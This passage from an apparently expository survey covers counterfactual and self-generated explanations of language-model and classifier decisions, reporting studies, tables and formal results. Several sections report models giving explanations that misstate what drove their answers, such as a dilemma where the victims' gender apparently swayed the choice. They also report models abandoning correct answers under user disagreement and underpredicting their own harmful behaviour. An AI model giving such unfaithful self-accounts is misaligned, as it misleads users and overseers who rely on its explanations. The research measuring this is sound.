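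They also compared three ways of asking for the edit. The plain prompt gives the model the text and its label and asks for a minimal change. The chat-history prompt makes the same request in the conversation where the model chose the label. The rationale prompt first asks which words caused the label, then tells the model to change only those words. In all three cases, the model labels the edited text separately. The table shows the flip rates for the Qwen models.

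| Parameters | Reviews: plain | Reviews: chat history | Reviews: rationale | Entailment: plain | Entailment: chat history | Entailment: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% | 9% | 12% | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| 3 billion | 22% | 28% | 29% | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| 7 billion | 65% | 75% | 81% | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| 14 billion | 81% | 86% | 74% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 96% | 90% |
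| 72 billion | 94% | 85% | 83% | 94% | 95% | 92% |

The two studies are compatible. Most of the improvement in the table occurs below 32 billion parameters, and the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion, so all their models may be in the range where additional size makes little difference.

The tasks also differ. A model can reverse a film review by replacing criticism with praise, which requires little knowledge of where its boundary is, but it needs much more of that knowledge to find the age at which it would start predicting a high income. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close each edit was to the original text. With the plain prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits to reviews had an average edit distance of 22% of the text. Some may have gone far past the boundary, as the unconstrained edits to houses did. The high flip rates on reviews are therefore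 most comparable to the near-perfect validity of unconstrained edits in the earlier study.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found some evidence that size matters among smaller models. In fresh contexts, Llama 3.3 70B produced more valid counterfactuals than Llama 3.1 8B on all six datasets. But the results for Mistral and Gemma were mixed. On natural language inference, 91% of the counterfactuals from Gemma's 9-billion-parameter model were valid, compared with 23% from the 27-billion-parameter model.

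The rationale prompt tended to make edits look better without making them more reliable. To measure agreement with people, Kalyvas and colleagues calculated the share of each model's changes that fell inside passages annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label. The rationale prompt had the highest overlap in 15 of 20 comparisons and kept the text closest to the original in 15. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reviews, the overlap rose from 43% with the plain prompt to 60% with the rationale prompt, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. A user would probably find the rationale prompt's edits more convincing, although more of them failed to change the model's prediction.

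The rationale prompt didn't always lower the flip rate. Its rate was lower than the chat-history prompt's in 13 of 20 comparisons, but lower than the plain prompt's in only nine. Those nine include every comparison for the three largest Qwen models. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found inconsistent effects with a similar prompt. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 47% on a set of hypothetical decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, but raised Gemma 2 27B's from 23% to 72% on natural language inference.

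### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

A self-generated counterfactual has to name an input that would change the model's answer. An ordinary written explanation can be useful without doing that, if it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help in this way on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

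In their test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, receives the question and answer, along with a description of a second patient who differs from the first in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors.

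The simulatability gain is the increase in the predictor's accuracy when it has the explanation. Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, Mayne, Kang and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. This is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so the normalised gain is 34.7%, meaning that the explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

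All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. This fits the studies of counterfactuals, where size mattered most among small models.

Randomness accounts for some of the remaining errors, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have reached 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations. Most of the shortfall therefore has some other cause.

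The gain may also overstate how much the explanations reveal. Without them, the predictors expected too many changes. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. An explanation could reduce these errors by making the original answer sound firm, even if it revealed little about the model's criterion. Better predictors also had less to gain. Accuracy rose by about 12 points with Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, but only about 5 with Gemini 3 Flash.

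### Misleading explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model.

One case was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, as the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill the women. Under its stated principle, GPT-5.2 should still have continued straight, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

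The swap suggests that the victims' gender influenced the decision, which neither a reader nor a predictor could have learned from the explanation.

Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. Some models scored below zero, including Gemma 3 12B at −30%. But the models did not generally conceal the influence of sensitive features. When they predicted incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not in sex or race. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from the difficulty of describing how the relevant features affect an answer.

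### Results with human readers

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth compared people with language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. These models could also answer that there was too little information to make a prediction, so part of the gain may come from giving that answer less often.

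The explanations raised the 28 human participants' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This added confidence could be harmful if people relied on their predictions. The language models agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human participants in this kind of test.

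The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the next question, but they could mislead when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

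Hong and Roth also found that the gain depends on how researchers write the second question. People gained 6 points when the new question added background facts, but nothing on average when language models had written it. This makes it risky to compare their results directly with those of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who took their second questions from existing datasets.

### Knowing the direction but not the threshold

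A model can describe part of its criterion correctly without being able to locate its decision boundary. Suppose a model labels houses expensive based only on whether their area is at least 4,000 square feet. It could accurately explain that its label depends only on area and that larger houses are more likely to be labeled expensive. A reader could then predict its labels for houses of 1,500 and 9,000 square feet, and predict that adding a bathroom wouldn't change them. But the reader couldn't tell whether the label changes at 3,500 or 4,000 square feet, and constructing a minimal counterfactual requires knowing that threshold.

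The test of written explanations seldom requires this kind of precision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues grouped numerical features into broad categories, such as an age between 40 and 50 or normal cholesterol, so an explanation can score well if it identifies the important features and the direction of their effects. In an earlier study, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked for the nearest input across the boundary, and a model that knew only the important features and their directions would usually fail to find it.

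An unconstrained counterfactual can reveal even less than a general explanation. When o3 proposed the largest possible house, it changed every feature in a sensible direction, but the edit didn't show which features mattered. If the model in the example proposed the same house, a reader might wrongly conclude that bedrooms, bathrooms and floors affected its label.

### Self-knowledge and general knowledge

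A model could also explain that larger houses cost more without using any information about itself, because most people and most models would agree. To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5, whose own explanations gave a normalised gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. It was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

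In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found no such advantage when models predicted their own behaviour. They tested 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly better with their own actual rates, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

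The two results may differ because the tasks differ. When a model explains an answer it has just given, the explanation may repeat reasoning that helped produce that answer. Predicting a rate across many situations requires information about how the model differs from other models. If so, a model may have a small advantage in explaining a particular decision but little general information about its own tendencies.

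### Predicting the effect of a given edit

Recognising an edit that would change its answer should be easier for a model than inventing one. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes this task in a benchmark for 18 models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. But when the researchers showed them the addition and asked whether it would change their answer, both predicted that it would not.

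If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can reach 95% accuracy on this task by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer. By this measure, some smaller models did better than several of the strongest ones, which again suggests that general ability does not guarantee accurate self-prediction.

Training can improve a language model's predictions about its own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward three open models for correct predictions, and all three improved on datasets not used in training. But this may not be self-knowledge in a strict sense, because in one comparison a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did.

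Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on edits to prompts from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma said that with inputs of 10 and 2 the function would return numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

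Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Models trained on these questions improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour produced weaker and more mixed results.

These tests do not cover models released in the autumn of 2026. If newer models predict the effects of edits more accurately, they could compare possible edits in their reasoning before proposing one. DeepSeek-R1 tried this with little success. For now, a self-generated counterfactual is best treated as a guess, which anyone with access to the model can check by running the edited text in a fresh context.

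## What a changed label does not show about reasoning

Running an edited text through a model shows whether the label changes, but not how the model reached either label or whether the same edit would matter in another text. Further edits can provide some of this information, but some of it requires looking inside the model.

### Several edits of the same size

At least three one-word edits make the toy review negative, so no single edit identifies *the* reason for its positive label. Many more such edits exist, because replacing "7/10" with almost any word in the vocabulary flips the label. A search that stopped at its first success could return the explanation that the review would have been negative if it had ended with "teapot".

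Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, counted such ties for ensembles of decision trees trained on 21 tabular datasets. They tried to list every input that got a different label with as few changed features as possible. Their program finished within five minutes in 3,327 cases, where it found between 1 and 17,697 equally close inputs, with a median of 19. It ran out of time in another 428.

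On the closest-world account of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual claim is true only if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its condition is true. Ignatiev and colleagues turn this into an explanation by joining all the closest counterfactuals with "or". The explanation includes every counterfactual at the smallest distance, but one with 17,697 parts is too long for anyone to read.

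A more practical response is to return a few diverse counterfactuals. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list diversity among the properties researchers want in a set of counterfactuals, and note that it can mean changing different attributes. For the toy review, one edit might change the rating and the other "wonderful", which would show that the label depends on both. But a program that measures diversity by the position of the edit would treat "4/10" and "teapot" as near duplicates. A user would still learn something from seeing both, because "4/10" adds criticism while "teapot" only removes praise.

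### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Even a complete list of the closest edits to one review shows only how the model labels texts similar to that review. Changing 7/10 to 4/10 makes the toy review negative, but a high rating is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. "A wonderful cast in a wonderful film. 4/10" scores +0.4 and is positive. If "unwatchable" again has a weight of −3.5, "Unwatchable. 7/10" scores −1.5 and is negative.

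Researchers in formal explainability, who use logical solvers to prove facts about classifiers, define two kinds of explanation for a label:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the label if their values changed and everything else stayed the same.

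"Minimal" means that the set would no longer qualify if it lost any of its features.

In a version of an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model labels a review positive if it praises both the plot and the cast, or if it gives a high rating. One review praises the cast but not the plot and gives no high rating, so its label is negative. Either praise for the plot or a high rating would change the label, so the plot and the rating are each a contrastive explanation. The only abductive explanation contains both. A review that neither praises the plot nor gives a high rating is negative whatever it says about the cast.

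An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set that can be edited to change it. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could change the label without touching the features that guarantee it. This relationship is called a duality because anyone who has all the explanations of one kind can calculate all those of the other. Someone with all the minimal edits could therefore work out which features were sufficient for the label, but a single edit isn't enough.

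*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a similar result for whole classes. It calls a minimal set of feature values an absolute explanation of a label if every input with those values gets that label, and a counterexample if every such input gets a different one. For the positive label in the example, "high rating" is an absolute explanation, and "no high rating and no praise for the plot" is a counterexample. An absolute explanation and a counterexample must disagree about at least one feature, because otherwise some input could fit both and the model would have to give it two labels. The theorem links explanations to adversarial examples, which the paper defines as the nearest inputs with a different label. That definition doesn't mention the true label, so the result applies equally to counterfactuals.

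These definitions can become trivial when applied to text. In the toy model, replacing any of the review's eight words with "unwatchable" makes the label negative, even if the word is "a". Every word is then a contrastive explanation by itself, and the only abductive explanation is the entire review. If the only permitted change is deletion, the rating is the only contrastive explanation and the only abductive one. Whether the rating is sufficient therefore depends on which edits the researcher allows, as well as on the model.

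### What has to stay the same

An ordinary counterfactual also does not show which other parts of the text the new label depends on. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose a stronger kind of explanation that specifies the features to change, their new values, and a set of supporting features that must keep their old values. The remaining features can vary freely without changing the new label.

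In the example, praising the plot makes the review positive as long as the review still praises the cast, whatever its rating, but a high rating makes it positive whatever it says about the plot or cast. A standard search would return both as single-feature edits, so the user couldn't tell that the second applies much more widely.

For the tree ensembles, the median explanation changed one feature and required seven others to stay fixed. For small neural networks, it changed one and required 17 to stay fixed, in datasets with an average of 27 features. These sets of fixed features may not be the smallest possible, but they suggest that even when changing one feature is enough to change the label, the effect often depends on much of the rest of the input.

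The calculation took a median of half a second or less per prediction. But the neural networks had at most 1,121 parameters, compared with about 100 million in BERT, and a position in a text can hold thousands of different words. These guarantees are still far from practical for the classifiers in this literature.

### Explaining a class instead of an input

Amgoud and Cooper state nine axioms, or properties one might want from a program that produces counterfactuals, and prove which combinations are possible. These combinations lead to five types of explanation.

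They illustrate these with a classifier that suggests an outing with a friend. It chooses the beach in hot weather. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The examples below, except in the first row, explain why it chose the mountains on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing.

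| Type | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every input in the class has these values | The classifier chooses the beach only in hot weather |
| Local necessary reason | Any replacement for this part of the input changes the label | At any other temperature, this friend wouldn't go to the mountains |
| Global sufficient reason | Any input with these values gets a different label | Freezing weather with a climber never leads to the mountains |
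| Local sufficient reason, sceptical | The same, using only values that this input lacks | Hot weather never leads to the mountains |
| Local sufficient reason, credulous | Putting these new values into this input changes its label | If the weather had been freezing, the choice would have been the cinema |

The claim is weakest in the credulous type. Freezing weather changes the classifier's choice for a climber, but the classifier still chooses the mountains for a skier. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce explanations of this type, including those that look for the closest input with a different label. The text edits in earlier sections are also of this type.

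Global explanations describe a class directly, so they come closest to stating what it means to the model, but they have to give up some other properties. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return a non-empty explanation while giving the same explanations to all inputs with the same label and using only values that the input lacks. A shared explanation for positive film reviews, for example, would need words that none of the reviews contain, but between them the reviews probably contain every common word.

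A global necessary reason for "positive" would be a word or phrase that appears in every review with that label, and such a word or phrase is unlikely to exist. Global sufficient reasons are easier to approximate. Adding "nobody" to the hypothesis changed nearly all of SNLI models' entailment predictions to other labels, so the word is close to a sufficient reason against entailment. But the experiment covered only one dataset, and a global reason has to hold for every possible input.

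### Redundant cues

Suppose that a model labels a review positive if its rating is high or if it contains the word "wonderful". The toy review meets both conditions. Changing only 7/10 to 4/10 leaves the label positive, and so does changing only "wonderful" to "weak". A user who tried one change at a time might conclude that neither the rating nor the word mattered, although either was enough for a positive label. Methods that score words by deleting them one at a time would give both a score of zero.

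Suppose a model labels a review positive if it has a high rating or contains the word "wonderful". For a review with both cues, the smallest counterfactual changes both. The same two-word edit would also flip the label in a model that requires both cues, but in that model either change would work alone. Testing each change separately therefore distinguishes the two models. If the label flips only when both cues change, each cue was sufficient by itself.

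Counterfactuals can reveal redundancy if the search finds the right combination of words to change. Reviewers often repeat their opinions, so the search may have to change several words at once, and a 200-word review has about 2.5 billion sets of five words. Classifiers' output probabilities can make the search easier. Removing one of five cues may lower the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.97, and a beam search can follow such small changes. The probabilities don't help if they stay the same until the last cue is removed.

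### How hard it is to find the smallest edit

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what computer scientists have proved about whether a better algorithm could avoid such a large search. For a single model that adds up weights, a program can find the smallest edit quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For standard neural networks with discrete inputs, deciding whether an edit below a given size exists is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed edit, but if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can quickly find such an edit in every case.

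A 2018 result limits how closely a fast algorithm can be sure to approximate the shortest edit. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm can guarantee an edit shorter than about ln *n* times the minimum for a network with *n* neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that is about seven times the minimum.

Artelt and colleagues prove a stronger result about the kind of score that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which combines the error in reaching the target output with the size of the edit. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p, even for networks with one hidden layer. Because the score also includes the error, the theorem doesn't directly imply that the edits themselves would be exponentially longer than necessary.

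These statements are about the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier. Artelt and colleagues note that approximate methods often produce useful explanations, and recommend aiming for good enough edits instead of the best ones. How close these methods come to the best edit varies a great deal. In the comparison by Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva on tree ensembles, changing one feature was typically enough. DiCE, which is designed to produce diverse counterfactuals, changed a median of two features, and the method of Wachter and colleagues changed a median of 16. Wachter's method isn't designed to minimise the number of features it changes, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

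An edit that changes the label shows that the change was sufficient to do so, but not how far the text was from the decision boundary, because a shorter edit may exist. Confirming that an edit is the smallest can be very hard, as Amgoud and Cooper prove for classifiers written as logical formulas.

### Changes that leave the label alone

Another way to learn about a model is to change a text as much as possible without changing its label. Mertes and colleagues proposed such examples in 2022 and called them alterfactuals. For a loan decision, an alterfactual might show that the applicant would have got the loan whatever their race. A search for flipped labels can't reveal this kind of insensitivity.

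Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, in *NOMATTERXAI*, developed a way to generate alterfactuals for text classifiers. Their method looks for an altered text x* that solves

maximise d(x, x*) subject to f(x*) = f(x) and |P(x*) − P(x)| ≤ 0.05

where P is the probability of the original label. The altered text must also stay similar in overall meaning, and each new word must belong to the same field as the old one, as "Democrats" and "Republicans" do.

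The program first deletes each word in turn to see how much the probability falls. Starting with the words that seem to matter least, it replaces each one with an opposite from ChatGPT or from ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. It keeps the replacement if the text still meets all the conditions. One alterfactual replaces "incoherent" with "coherent" in "Your comment makes no sense and is incoherent".

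Across four datasets and three classifiers, the method found alterfactuals for 78% to 96% of texts with ConceptNet and 68% to 90% with ChatGPT. When the ConceptNet version could change several words, it changed only two to five on average, so most of these texts fall far short of the largest possible change.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether alterfactuals could reveal gender bias. A classifier that ignores gender should keep its label when gendered words change, so it should have more alterfactuals. As expected, the program found alterfactuals less often for classifiers with higher measured bias, with a correlation of −0.74. But the correlation was almost as strong, at −0.71, when the program could change any words, so it may not depend on changing gendered words in particular.

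In a user study, about 120 participants saw how often each of two classifiers gave the same decision when gender was changed in 500 texts, then tried to pick the less biased classifier. They did better than chance for all three pairs of classifiers. This suggests that people can use a summary of many alterfactuals, but the study didn't test whether reading the individual texts helped.

Redundant cues can make an alterfactual misleading. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it has a high rating or the word "wonderful". When a review has both, deleting either one doesn't change the label, so the program marks both as unimportant. If the program starts by replacing "wonderful" with "awful", the label stays positive. Lowering the rating as well would change the label, so the program discards that edit. The user would conclude that the review is positive no matter how good the cast is,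 although "wonderful" would decide the label of a review without a rating. If the program had started with the rating, the rating would have seemed irrelevant instead.

An abductive explanation avoids this problem because it covers every combination of values for the features it leaves out. An alterfactual tests only one combination, so it can show that a change made no difference in one text, but calling the feature irrelevant requires tests in other texts too.

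### The same labels from different computations

More or better edits can reduce all the problems described so far, but they can't distinguish between two models whose labels match on every text.

The model that considers the plot, the cast and the rating has three yes-or-no features, and so eight possible inputs. One program could apply the rule to each input, while another could look up the label in a table of all eight. By definition, counterfactuals depend only on the labels and the distance between inputs, so both programs have the same ones. Even a user who had seen all of them couldn't tell whether a program used the rule or the table.

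No real language model could be a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a table of all ten-token texts would need about 6 × 10^44 entries. A network with far fewer parameters must compress the task somehow, so it probably uses some general procedure, but this doesn't show which one.

For example, one program might check the rating first and look for "wonderful" only if the rating isn't high. Another might always check both. They give every review the same label, so they have the same counterfactuals. But the first program stops at the toy review's 7/10 rating and never looks for "wonderful", while the second finds both cues. Whether "wonderful" played any part in the decision therefore depends on the program.

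A defender of counterfactuals can again treat each edit as an experiment, and an experiment doesn't need to describe the computation. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. On this account, a factor caused an outcome if intervening on the factor changes the outcome, so a valid edit already explains the label causally.

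There is a good case for using counterfactuals to explain a model's labels, but they don't describe its reasoning. A counterfactual explains a label by what is in the text, so the explanation is the same for every program that assigns the same labels. It also requires changing one factor at a time, and replacing "wonderful" with "weak" changes two.

Under interventionism, however, a researcher can change both the text and the values that a network calculates on the way to its answer.

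### Changing the internal representation

Jacovi and colleagues intervene on the last step of a classifier. By then, the network has turned the text into a list of numbers, h. Each label has its own list of weights, w, and its score is w · h. To compare the predicted label p with an alternative q, they subtract one list of weights from the other and keep only the part of h that lies in the resulting direction:

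u = w_p − w_q

h' = (u · h / u · u) u

Suppose the weights are (2, 1) for entailment and (0, 1) for neutral, and h is (0.5, 3). The scores are 4 and 3, and u is (2, 0). The second number in h adds 3 to both scores, so it can't explain why entailment scores higher. The method removes it, leaving (0.5, 0) and scores of 1 and 0. The difference between the scores is still 1.

Jacovi and colleagues combine this step with another intervention, such as masking a word or removing a concept from h. They remove a concept by eliminating every direction a linear classifier could use to detect it. They then measure how far the probability of p falls relative to that of q.

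The method was applied to a RoBERTa model trained on natural language inference. One concept was overlap, meaning that all the content words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. Removing this concept reduced the model's preference for entailment over neutral by 0.433, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but reduced its preference for entailment over contradiction by only 0.006. So the model seems to use overlap mainly to decide between entailment and neutral, which a changed label alone wouldn't show.

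They also studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Gender had by far the largest effect on the choice between paralegal and attorney, at 0.804. The two jobs are similar, but 9% of the paralegals in the dataset were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys.

The method assumes that the last layer represents the concept linearly. If removing the concept has no effect, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer. Something like this happened when the researchers tried to remove negation from the hypothesis. The results were inconclusive, so they rewrote the sentences by hand to include a negation without changing their meaning. The rewritten sentences shifted the model towards contradiction, so editing the text detected an influence that the internal method had missed.

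### Counterfactual representations

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) changes the value of a concept, such as gender, in BERT's representation of a text. Removing the concept would measure its overall influence, but wouldn't show what would happen if the concept had a different value. The method splits the representation into a part that linearly predicts gender and a part that doesn't. It keeps the second part unchanged and uses it to estimate what the first part would have been for the other gender. The classifier then labels the altered representation.

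This lets researchers ask about changes that would be hard to write as text. For instance, changing the gender in a biography can involve much more than swapping the pronouns. Lemberger and Saillenfest show that their result matches the average counterfactual in Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation if the representations follow a statistical model with linear relationships and normally distributed variation.

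The test of the method used 40,000 artificial texts about people's moods, for which a program could write the real counterfactuals. It compared the classifier's predictions for the altered representations with its predictions for these counterfactual texts.

| Concept changed | Classifier's training data | Same prediction | Real average effect | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Unrelated to mood | 82.7% | 0.159 | 0.013 |
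| Gender | Correlated with mood | 71.8% | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Unrelated to mood | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Correlated with mood | 73.9% | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The effects measure how far the predicted probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions matched least often for the biased classifiers, the ones people would most want to explain. The average effects were fairly accurate for them, but far too small for the classifiers trained on balanced data. In the balanced classifiers, rewriting the text evidently changed the predictions in ways the linear intervention didn't reproduce. One possible reason is that replacing a name or a pronoun also alters parts of the representation that have nothing to do with gender or race.

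### Side effects of internal changes

An internal intervention supports a claim about a concept only if it changes that concept and little else. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, tested this on language models that write text. An intervention's effect on such models is hard to measure because they choose words partly at random, so two texts can differ because of the intervention or by chance.

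Ravfogel and colleagues separate the two by treating each choice as

next token = argmax over w of (score(w) + noise(w))

where the noise comes from a standard probability distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Given a text that the original model wrote, they infer noise values that could have produced it. They then run the altered model with the same noise. Any difference between the two texts must come from the intervention.

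In one experiment, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continued the opening words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, with and without interventions on the models. The sentences had little to do with the interventions, so the altered models should have written nearly the same text as the originals. The most precise intervention changed a single fact in GPT2-XL's knowledge, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, yet the edit distance between the original and new continuations was still 10% to 15% of the text. Other interventions, such as steering a model towards honesty or changing the gender it represents, had larger effects. Small differences accumulate in these models because each word depends on the ones before it.

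The targeted changes were also incomplete. In 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model changed the location to Rome only 54.6% of the time and often changed unrelated details.

These results don't transfer directly to classifiers. Jacovi and colleagues change only the final representation, so their interventions have no later words or layers to affect. But the results are a good reason to test any internal intervention on texts where the concept is absent. If the labels change there too, the intervention is altering something besides the concept.

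The choice of Gumbel noise is also an assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible intervention but differ on what a particular text would have been, so no experiment on the language model's outputs could distinguish them. This problem affects a language model that samples a chain of reasoning before it answers, but not a classifier that always gives the same text the same label, since chance plays no part in the classifier's decision.
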